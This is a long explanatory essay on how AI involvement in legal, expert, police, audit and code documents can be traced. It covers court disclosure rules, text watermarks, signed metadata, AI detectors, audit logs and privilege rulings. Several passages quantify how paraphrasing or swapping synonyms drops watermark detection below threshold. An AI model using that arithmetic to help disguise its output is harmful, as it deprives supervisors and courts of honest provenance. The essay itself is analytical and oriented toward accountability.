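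New South Wales has had a stricter rule since February 2025. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, or to rephrase a witness's evidence. Each document must state that AI was not used in this way. The note exempts tools that only correct spelling or grammar or transcribe speech. So software may change "we was" to "we were", but not "he was angry" to "he was furious". The rule is clear in extreme cases like these, but a chatbot told to "tidy this up" will often make both kinds of change at once.

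### Experts

The references in an expert report are as easy to check as a lawyer's, but the opinion is valuable because a qualified person formed it. Experts may also have good reasons to use AI, such as finding material in thousands of documents, so a declaration that they used none would often be false.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota about a law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Its citations, which readers could check, included two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by his opinions but explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and he believed it had filled in citations where he had left himself notes to add them.

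In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She found his explanation plausible but no longer trusted him. Correcting the references might have been enough for a legal argument, because a judge can assess one without trusting its author. But Hancock's opinion relied on his own care and expertise, so she could not assess it without trusting him.

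The state's lawyers had not known about the false references. Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. That goes further than the rulings on lawyers who relied on colleagues, which stop short of requiring a signer to ask. Starting with experts makes sense because a lawyer can check a colleague's cases without help but can't check whether an expert did the thinking.

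The Council's final report recommends that experts disclose any AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, with enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. In February, the Council had wanted experts always to identify the tool. CMS reports that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had complained that nobody had specified how much detail experts would need to give.

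Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, gave some of that detail at a conference for expert witnesses in November. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she expects the declaration to cover the expert's method and why AI was appropriate, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She urged experts to start disclosing at once, even where AI influenced their evidence only indirectly, and to tell the solicitor who hired them before they use it. An expert who doesn't disclose AI use could face close questioning in cross-examination. She sees a deeper risk that experts will hand over their judgment to software and lose their independence.

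Telling the solicitor beforehand is probably the most useful part of this advice, because the solicitor can still say no or ask the expert to keep a record. SC Gen 23 goes further by requiring experts in New South Wales to get the court's permission before using generative AI to draft a report.

*Cornwall Council v M*, a family case, shows why disclosure matters even when there are no false references. An independent social worker used Copilot in writing a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and an addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and, as So reports, could not give the evidence much weight. A parenting assessment is nearly all judgment, so if the social worker did not form that judgment, someone else has to do the assessment again.

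The Council cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which a fifth of the 525 experts had used AI in their role as expert witnesses. The survey doesn't show how many of them had told the lawyers.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

A police report is an early form of the officer's testimony. It records what the officer saw and why they acted, prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and the officer may reread it before giving evidence a year later. Since April 2024, Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, has sold a tool called Draft One that writes a first draft of the report. It transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer then fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it.

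Much of a police report that AI drafts from camera footage can be checked against the recording, such as whether the driver said "I had two beers". But the officer's reason for searching the car may be a smell or a movement that the camera missed. If the draft offers a plausible reason and the officer leaves it in, the footage can't show whether the officer had that reason at the time. Errors about plain facts also get through. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI, and mentioned an otherwise excellent one that placed an officer at a scene where the officer had never been.

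California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with this directly. When an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the police department must make sure that:

- the report says so and names the program
- the officer signs to confirm having reviewed it and that the facts are true
- the department keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report
- an audit trail identifies who used the AI and which footage or audio went into it

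This is much more than American courts usually ask of lawyers. It also lets a prosecutor who receives the report see from the page that AI helped write it, and lets defense lawyers ask for the draft.

The first draft, which Draft One originally did not keep, has caused the most argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that an Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. That view has some merit. Officers who type their own reports don't usually save every version, and a defense lawyer could make an innocent correction look sinister, even if the officer had only fixed a street name the software misheard.

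The bill answers part of this objection by saying that a draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a lawyer can't simply treat the machine's wording as something the officer once said. An officer who is challenged about a sentence can also blame the software, and only the draft would show a court whether the officer added the sentence, changed it or signed what the software wrote. An unedited draft would not prove that the officer failed to read it, but a run of unedited drafts from the same officer should worry a supervisor.

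Utah passed a weaker law, also in 2025. It requires a disclaimer on reports written with generative AI and a certification that the author has checked them, but it does not require departments to keep the draft. A reader therefore learns that AI contributed but not which sentences it wrote.

Even California's record can lack an account that the officer gave before reading the AI draft. In *Godwin*, Judge Klein wanted the first drafts because the witnesses had written them before using ChatGPT. The first draft that California preserves is written by AI, and officers read its fluent account of the incident before they start editing. Reading it may affect what they remember. A department could avoid this by having officers dictate a few sentences about what they saw and why they acted before they open the draft, but SB 524 does not require it.

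## What watermarks, file metadata and AI detectors can show

California police departments now have to keep the AI's first draft of a report. Few other workplaces do, so a supervisor who wonders whether AI wrote a document usually has only the finished text. Several techniques are meant to show from the text or the file that AI was involved. A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in generated text that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record attached to a file. Ordinary commercial AI detectors need neither and classify a text by its style.

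### How a watermark gets into the words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random. A watermark changes how the model picks.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the "green list" method, which is the easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software does three things:

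1. It uses the preceding token to set the starting point of a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary into a favored "green" list and a "red" list, often half each.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.

The same preceding token always produces the same split. A detector that has the generator can therefore rebuild every list from the text, without the prompt or the model, and count the green tokens. Someone who has never seen the lists will write a green token about half the time.

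The bonus matters only when more than one word could plausibly come next. At a strength that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, a model choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red, picks the green one 88 percent of the time. But after "Barack", "Obama" is so likely that the bonus has little effect.

The detector turns its count into a score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens tested, g is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list, and G is the number of green tokens found. Chance would produce about gT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gT. A common threshold is 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

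If half the vocabulary is on each list, a passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, should contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If the detector finds 140, the z-score is 5.7, which is a clear detection. This watermark is fairly weak compared with those in the original experiments, where 200-token passages in the style of news articles averaged 159.5 green tokens and the detector caught 98.4 percent of the passages.

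If a colleague rewrites half the passage by hand, the 100 original tokens that remain include about 70 green ones, but the 100 new tokens include only about 50. The expected total falls to 120 and z to 2.8. Only about one unmarked passage in 400 scores that high, so the result is suspicious but below the threshold. In practice the score would probably fall a little further, because each changed word also changes the green list for the word after it.

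Citations are too short for this test. A citation is perhaps 25 tokens long, so at the same 70 percent rate its z is only 2.0. It would need 23 green tokens out of 25 to reach the detection threshold. Testing the three chatbot citations that the partner pasted into the 30-citation brief together would raise z to only about 3.5, and the tester would already have to know which three to pick.

Testing a whole brief can miss a short watermarked passage. If one such passage of 200 tokens sits in an otherwise human-written brief of 6,000, its 40 extra green tokens are about what chance alone could produce in a document that long, and z is 1.0. A reviewer could instead test the brief in 30 separate passages, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent per passage, a brief written entirely by people would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one flag.

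Legal writing can also make watermark detection less reliable. In the 2023 experiments, most of the passages the detector missed were ones where the model had reproduced memorized text, as it does when it quotes a statute accurately. Repetition can cause the opposite error, a false positive. If "summary judgment" happens to be a green pair, a lawyer who types it 40 times will raise the score of a brief written without AI. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

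### SynthID-Text and its tournament

The green-list method makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. Newer methods avoid this on average. The best known is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Claude uses a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates from its own probabilities, often drawing the same token more than once. A secret key, combined with the previous few tokens, gives each candidate a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. Each round compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. The model adds the last remaining candidate to the text.

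Anthropic uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the tournament has one round with two randomly drawn candidates. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" has a 75 percent chance of winning, because it loses only when both draws are "grey". After other preceding words, the key may favour "grey". Across many contexts and keys, each word still comes up half the time, and a reader sees nothing unusual. But someone with the key can recalculate the scores and see that high-scoring words appear more often than expected by chance.

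When the next word is nearly certain, the candidates are all the same word and the tournament has no effect. The system also deliberately picks a token without the watermark when the sequence of tokens before it has already appeared, as Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test*.

Desyatirikov tried to find out, without the key, whether Claude Fable 5.1 carried the watermark that Anthropic says it does. The test has a model repeatedly copy out a number and then choose one of four fruits, to see whether the number shifts the choice. A published version of the test found no shift in ten attempts. A redesigned version found one, but Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, and the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. The audit collected nearly 5,000 responses to test only whether the model was watermarked.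 A partner with one finished brief and no key has no realistic way to test the brief for a watermark.

### Who marks text, and who can check

Most of the large providers now mark at least some text:

- Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026).
- Anthropic marks text from every Claude model released since August 2, 2026, and has added marks to many older ones. This applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through other companies' clouds.
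- OpenAI announced a method called textGrain on October 5, 2026. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union within weeks, while business customers using its programming interface can turn marking on anywhere.
- Mistral, a French developer, published its own method, Keyrings, on December 2.

Access to the detectors is much narrower. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organizations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, researchers and educational bodies, plus selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with European law. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organizations. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them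 (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark.

An American associate who drafts with ChatGPT therefore probably leaves no watermark, and one who drafts with Claude leaves a watermark that the supervising partner can't check. OpenAI cites the risk of misses and false positives as a reason to keep detectors closed, and a public detector would quickly be used in workplace disputes that it isn't good enough to settle.

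Even a partner with access would need several detectors. Each provider has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector does not show whether the draft came from ChatGPT or Gemini.

In OpenAI's published figures, textGrain's detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones when set to flag 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake. Detection was much worse for mathematics. Replacing a tenth of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports better results, 91 to 95 percent on 256-token texts with a false-positive target of 0.1 percent, but those figures are for unedited text.

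An associate who turns a chatbot's outline into a brief will often change more than a quarter of the words without trying to hide anything. Rewriting doesn't always destroy a watermark. Adobe cites later work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which the pattern survived paraphrasing, but confident detection needed more text. Watermark detection works best on a long memo that someone has barely edited, which is also the kind of draft that ought to worry a supervisor most.

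A positive result is hard to interpret too. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark can't show how much of a text is AI-written. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own writing could mark it as AI.

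That worry seems right for translation, where Claude chooses every word, but exaggerated for proofreading. A witness who writes a statement in Polish and has Claude translate it could end up with an English text that is marked throughout, even though the account is entirely their own. If Claude corrects only a few commas and verbs, nearly all the words are still the writer's, so the detector has almost nothing to find.

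### Signed file metadata

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its date and author. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for metadata that people can trust more than a typed label. The software that makes a file records which tool produced it, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. If somebody alters the content after the record is signed, the fingerprint no longer matches.

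A big advantage of signed metadata over text watermarks is that readers can check it without anyone's permission. Anthropic offers a free checker for files made with Claude, and other tools that support C2PA can read the same record. A valid signature is also much stronger evidence than a high z score, because it doesn't depend on word counts or luck. However, it shows only that Claude created or processed the file and doesn't identify the user.

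The record is easily lost because it is attached to the file rather than to the text. If a law firm associate copies four paragraphs into another document, the record does not go with them, and the new document's ordinary properties may well name the associate as its author. OpenAI warns that credentials on images can also disappear when someone uploads and downloads a picture, changes its format, resizes it or takes a screenshot.

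So C2PA is more useful for a consultant's slides than for a brief. The formats Anthropic gives as examples (PNG, JPG and SVG) are all for images. A client who receives an AI-made chart as the original image file can check where it came from, but may find no record if the consultant pasted the chart into a presentation and exported that as a PDF. An outline sent in the body of an email, as co-counsel's might be, has no file to carry a credential.

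### Detectors that need no key

Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work on text from any model, watermarked or not, and anyone can use them. They look for habits of phrasing and other statistical patterns that are more common in machine writing than in human writing. Anthropic gives the example of frequent use of the word "quietly".

A watermark detector's false-positive rate can be calculated from the way the key works, but this isn't possible for AI detectors that don't rely on a watermark. Li Chen and Kim, two AI safety researchers, note that these detectors offer no mathematical guarantee and that their error rates vary with style, topic and length. A vendor's figure for student essays may therefore be a poor guide to legal briefs. A supervising lawyer would want to know the error rates for legal drafts that several people have edited, but there seem to be no good published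 figures.

Even good error rates wouldn't show how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how much of the material AI wrote. Suppose a detector did as well as OpenAI's does on short marked passages, catching 80 percent of AI text and wrongly flagging 1 percent of human text. That is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. A firm runs it on 1,000 passages:

| Share written by AI | AI passages flagged | Human passages flagged | Chance a flagged passage is AI | Chance an unflagged passage is AI |
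|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 640 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 99.7% | 45% |

The first row resembles a firm that has banned AI and whose lawyers mostly obey. A partner who confronted every flagged associate there would be wrong more than half the time. If the false-positive rate were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, about six flags in seven would be wrong.

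The last row is closer to an office where nearly all the juniors use AI. A flag there is almost always right, but it adds little to what the partner could already assume. The problem is that almost half of the unflagged passages are AI too. Editing makes this worse. If the detector caught only 17 percent of AI passages, as textGrain's did after heavy synonym swapping, about 77 percent of the unflagged passages would be AI.

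Discussions of detectors usually focus on false accusations, which is reasonable when a student or employee could be punished. For a supervisor deciding what to check, the false reassurance in the last row is probably more dangerous, because it would give a partner a reason to skip the passages that the associate had reworded without reading the cases.

### What European law requires

Most of this year's new watermarks exist because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide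 turnover.

The marking duty covers providers outside Europe if people in the EU use the output, which is why American companies are complying. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region.

The marking duty doesn't cover source code or AI that only assists with standard editing. A voluntary code of practice, which has around 190 signatories according to Anthropic, sets out how providers can comply. It doesn't require watermarks on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (Search Engine Journal). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the drafters had discussed this threshold with the big providers and that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). The threshold is sensible for small talk with a chatbot, but it also means that a partner who asks for three supporting cases may get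 an answer that no provider had to mark.

A study for the European Commission (2026) judged marking techniques on five criteria, including accessibility (how easily people can check a mark and interpret the result) and interoperability (whether one approach to detection could work across providers). It called existing techniques promising. For people in an ordinary office, though, they currently do worst on these two criteria.

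Article 50 also requires deployers, the businesses and other bodies that use AI professionally, to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't need to label text that has gone through human review or editorial control if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, which the European Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility. The review has to be a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and LoDuca's reading for "flow" in Mata presumably wouldn't either.

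Under a rule like this, a report such as Deloitte's on Australia's welfare system would have needed either a label or a genuine review. The exception for reviewed work, like the American courts' approach to signatures, relies on a responsible person checking the text. It applies only to the visible label, so a properly reviewed report can go out without one and still carry the provider's invisible watermark.

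None of this requires colleagues to tell each other whether they used AI. An internal draft isn't published, and most legal briefs are written to persuade a judge rather than to inform the public. Under the rules, though, a company remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control. A consulting firm could therefore have to label text for the public as AI-generated even though its partners believe a freelancer wrote it by hand, and the Act gives the firm no way to find out.

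### What each technique can answer in an edited document

Once several people have edited a document, these techniques leave most of the four questions about AI use unanswered:

| Technique | Did AI contribute? | Which passages? | Prompt and output? | What has anyone checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Sometimes, if the passage is long and lightly edited and the reader has the right detector | Roughly, a few hundred words at a time | No | No |
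| C2PA metadata | Yes for an intact file, no for pasted text | An image file, but not a paragraph | No | No |
| Detector without a key | A probability, which depends on how common AI drafting is | A weak guess | No | No |

Local counsel could run all three checks on the 30-citation brief on Friday afternoon and still miss both bad citations. The PDF would carry no credential from co-counsel's chatbot, and the partner's invented case would be too short to test. The real case that doesn't support its sentence came from co-counsel's outline. A detector might flag the paragraph around it, but might equally flag a paragraph that the associate had built around cases read in full. At best, local counsel would learn that AI had probably helped with part of the argument, which co-counsel would have told them if asked.

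## What audit logs and version histories record

A finished document contains little evidence of how people made it, but the software they used may have kept a good deal. An audit log, kept outside the document, records who used which tool, when, and with what input and output. A version history shows who changed which words in the document. A supervisor who has both can often work out what a chatbot wrote without guessing from the style. Few supervisors have both, and the records they most want are the most likely to be missing.

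### What each record holds

On Thursday evening, the partner in the 30-citation example asked a chatbot for cases to support a thin section. A complete log entry for that request might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | The partner |
| Time | Thursday, 7:42 p.m. |
| Model | Name and version |
| Prompt | A request for three cases supporting the section's main point |
| Sources retrieved | None |
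| Output | A paragraph with three citations |

The "sources retrieved" line is easy to overlook and may be the most useful. Some legal tools search a database of real decisions before they answer, and a log can list what they found. If the line is empty, the model probably produced the citations from memory, and someone should look them up at once. The model version is also useful because error rates vary widely between models. But the entry doesn't show whether the partner pasted the answer into the brief or threw it away.

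A version history might show that at 7:51 a partner's account added 85 words to a brief, all in the same second. Nobody types that fast, so the partner must have pasted them, but lawyers routinely paste text from old briefs, emails and their own notes. The history lists the words under the partner's name wherever they came from, just as the redline in Johnson v. Dunn showed Reeves's additions without showing that ChatGPT had supplied them.

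Version histories are also easy to lose. Accepting all the tracked changes in a Word file removes the marks, and a PDF has none. Many law firms strip hidden data from documents before sending them outside the firm, because old edits can reveal confidential advice. The history therefore tends to disappear when the work passes to someone who doesn't know how it was made.

### Matching a log to a document

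Joining the two records is fairly simple in principle:

1. Take each passage from the version history, with the account that added it and the time.
2. Search that person's AI log for the same words shortly before.
3. If they appear in an answer, check whether they were already in the prompt.

Searching only the outputs in a chatbot's log can misidentify a person's writing as machine-written. Suppose an associate writes a 120-word paragraph and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. The log will record the whole corrected paragraph as the chatbot's output, although 112 of its words may be the associate's. The associate's original paragraph is in the prompt.

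This method works particularly well for citations, which are too short for a watermark detector. A case name with a volume and page number is almost unique, so an ordinary text search will find it. In Lacey, Copeland could not say nine days later which of his three AI tools had produced which citation. If all three had kept full logs, he could have found out in a few minutes.

Matching chatbot logs against a document's version history works badly for tracing ideas. If an associate keeps a chatbot's sequence of arguments but rewrites every sentence, there is no shared wording to match. A match can also mislead, since a chatbot may suggest a famous case that the associate had already read. Shared wording is usually good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show who thought of it first.

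### The 30-citation brief as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard vocabulary for records like these. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes provenance as a graph, and the prov documentation's *The PROV Data Model* summarizes its three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file or a draft.
- An activity is something that happens over time and acts on entities, such as editing.
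- An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

Named links join the nodes. For example, a draft "was derived from" an earlier one, and an associate "acted on behalf of" a partner. Here is the brief drawn this way, without the activities to save space. Nobody at the partner's firm can see the links marked "missing" if co-counsel and the partner used personal accounts.

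```
Filed PDF (local counsel)
└─ was derived from: final brief, 30 citations (partner)
   ├─ was derived from: full draft, 27 citations (associate)
   │  └─ was derived from: outline, 18 citations (co-counsel)
   │     └─ was derived from: first chatbot's answer   [MISSING]
   └─ was derived from: second chatbot's answer        [MISSING]

Associate       acted on behalf of   partner
First chatbot   acted on behalf of   co-counsel        [MISSING]
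Second chatbot  acted on behalf of   partner           [MISSING]
```

The graph looks complete even with links missing, because every document has an author and the outline appears to be co-counsel's own research. A reader would have no reason to ask about gaps and would attribute 21 of the 30 citations to the wrong origin, including both bad ones.

Work accounts would fix only part of this. If the partner used the firm's chatbot, the firm's log would contain the request for three cases. Co-counsel's log would belong to another firm, which has no obvious reason to share it. Local counsel, at a third firm, would see neither log. PROV can describe links across organizations, but someone has to record the links and pass them on.

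Under W3C's definition of delegation, the agent who delegates "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". Co-counsel therefore has some responsibility for the outline even if nobody recorded the chatbot's involvement. Without that record, however, the associate has one less reason to read the 18 cases.

### What workplace products keep, and for how long

In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant described two separate stores of data. The audit record showed who had used Copilot, when, in which program and with which files, but did not include the text of the prompt or the answer. Microsoft kept this record for 180 days by default. Copilot stored the text in the user's mailbox, where authorized staff could search for it, and the employer's settings determined how long it stayed there.

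An administrator who opened only the audit record would see that the partner used Copilot at 7:42 but not what the partner asked. The administrator would also need the text to match the log to a brief.

According to OpenAI's documentation from the same period, ChatGPT's business version let an employer's administrators export conversations and decide how long to keep them. With a personal account, the user kept the history and could delete it, and the employer had no access.

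A retention period of 180 days would have covered most of the failures in court, where even Judge Neals's explanation came within four months. It is too short for a witness statement that a barrister challenges at a trial two years later. California's SB 524 avoids this problem for police reports by requiring the AI draft to be kept as long as the report, and a law firm could do the same by filing the relevant AI exchanges with the case papers.

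### Auditors' working papers

Auditors were recording who did what long before chatbots existed. AS 1215, the American standard for audits of listed companies, requires working papers that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit see who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. ISA 230, its international counterpart, requires much the same, along with a record of the extent of the review.

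Both standards set a deadline for assembling the final file. The American deadline was 45 days until a recent amendment cut it to 14, and the international deadline is ordinarily 60 days. After the deadline, auditors may not remove anything during the retention period, which is seven years in the United States and ordinarily at least five elsewhere. An auditor who adds a paper after the deadline has to record who added it, when and why.

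Neither standard depends on whether a person or a machine typed the words. Working papers mainly address the last of the four questions about a draft, which is who has checked what since it was written. They also identify the items tested. A similar paper for the Friday brief would have had a line for each of the 30 cases, and the associate would have had to write something beside the 18 from co-counsel. The associate could honestly have written "Confirmed that it exists", and the partner would have known from this that nobody at the firm had read those cases.

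People fill in working papers, and a person can initial a page without doing the work. Someone could have a chatbot summarize 40 contracts, skim the summary and sign as the person who reviewed them. An AI log would be a useful check. If it showed the summary arriving at 4:10 and the working paper showed the review finishing at 4:15, a manager would have good reason to ask whether the reviewer had read the contracts.

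### Linux tries labeling AI-written code

Software teams usually store their code in a system such as Git, which combines something close to a log with a version history. Each saved change, called a commit, includes its author's name and a message. For any line of a program, a reader can find the commit that last changed it in seconds. If the commit message mentions an AI assistant, the line probably came from that assistant. Lawyers generally can't trace a line in a brief this way.

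The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried recording AI use on a large scale. Under a rule introduced with version 7.0, contributors who used AI were to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model version. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, says that only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line and that this person takes full responsibility for the code.

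Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained in July that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody knew what the information was for. The project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (a large language model). Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording the kind of help instead. The tag might then read "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would be more useful to a reviewer than the model's name or the fact that one was used.

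At a summit in Prague on October 8, senior developers agreed to drop the requirement to tag AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10 percent, carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models. That guess may not hold for changes, but if 90 percent of them also involved AI, only one in nine AI-assisted changes was tagged, and 89 percent of untagged changes were AI-assisted.

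Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Maintainers could do little about either group. A developer on the kernel mailing list pointed out that someone who left off the tag could simply deny using AI, and there would be "no definite proof". It was also unclear when the tag was required. Another contributor asked how much AI help should require it, and gave as examples a patch that a model had written in one go and one that a model had written but a person had carefully reviewed.

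Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the tag in July. He said that it was already useful for many patches in his areas and that if people lied about it, "that's on them". By October he supported removing it. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), several prominent maintainers supported the removal as of October 16, but nobody had merged it into the official documentation.

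The maintainers still wanted the information. Two of them said in the July discussion that they used it to decide how to review a patch. They needed it when the patch arrived, and did not care about statistics. Participants at the summit suggested putting it in the cover letter, the note that accompanies a set of patches, and leaving it out of the permanent history.

LPAR (2026) objects in the blog post *Corporate Linux* that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote the code. Investigators would lose useful information, but a tag that appeared on only one in nine AI-assisted patches would have misled them, and people didn't consult it much when they could. In September, Linus Torvalds, the creator and leader of Linux, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly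 in jest* that the kernel already had a tag that could have been used to check this properly, but nobody had looked. By November, Torvalds (2026) proposed in *Linux 7.4-rc2* to stop mentioning AI-driven fixes and "just take it for granted".

Logging can still be useful in an office, because an employer's own AI accounts can record every exchange automatically, whereas the kernel relied on thousands of contributors across many companies to add a label themselves. Code reviewers also have checks that reviewers of a brief lack. They can run the code, and *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes how the kernel project now has several AI models examine each patch.

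A less noticed part of the kernel's guidance may be more useful to other professions. It says that anyone who uses AI to fix a bug should state what they could not build, test or reproduce, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. A lawyer could follow the same rule by writing "I have not opened these three cases".

### Can the other side get the log?

Lawyers' serious objection to keeping logs is that an opponent may obtain them, including any prompts about the weak points of a case. American law offers two protections. Work-product protection covers case preparation, and Hessert invoked it against Judge Wang's certificate. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges considered whether conversations with a chatbot qualify for protection and reached opposite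 results.

In United States v. Heppner, a criminal case in New York, the defendant used the public version of Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. According to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026), the FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers conceded that they had not told him to create the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, two of his reasons were that the terms allowed the platform to train on what users typed and share that text with third parties, including the government, and that the defendant had prepared the documents without instruction from counsel. He also held that giving the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

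Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a Michigan employment discrimination case, Warner v. Gilbarco, used ChatGPT to prepare court papers. The defendants demanded "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit, as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Warner v Gilbarco*. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to produce them. In passages quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading information to one waived protection, hardly any modern drafting would be protected.

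Differences between the cases help explain the results. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her prompts were part of preparing the case, whereas Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the research. The two protections also work differently, because telling an outsider something usually destroys attorney-client privilege, but work product generally loses its protection only if the disclosure makes it likely that an opponent will see it.

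Commentators disagree about how broadly Heppner applies. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision and describes it as a finding that the defendant waived his protection by typing privileged information into a public tool. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* stresses that the judge found no waiver of work-product protection, because the documents had never qualified for it. The difference matters to lawyers, whose own prompts could be at risk if typing into a public chatbot gives up work-product protection. The ruling has little bearing on prompts that a lawyer writes for a case if the defendant's documents never had that protection.

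Neither decision involved a law firm's log from its own business account. National Law Review singles out a represented party using a business AI product as the case that matters most. On both judges' reasoning, a firm's log should be fairly safe from disclosure when a lawyer wrote the prompts for a lawsuit and the provider's contract keeps them confidential. Rakoff left room for this when he wrote that, in different circumstances, Claude might arguably have worked like a highly trained professional. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats that remark as an invitation to lawyers. The law is still developing, and Hinshaw's *Attorneys Weigh In on Work Product, Attorney-Client Privilege in the AI Age* adds a third federal case from 2026, Morgan v. V2X in Colorado, to those lawyers are discussing.

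An opponent who shows a substantial need for work product and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere can sometimes obtain it, though courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy more strongly. Lawyers may also give up their prompts to explain a mistake, as Schwartz did in Mata. Consultants and auditors usually have no comparable protection for their prompts unless they are helping with a lawsuit. A client suing over a faulty report could demand the log, and the consultant would probably have to produce it.

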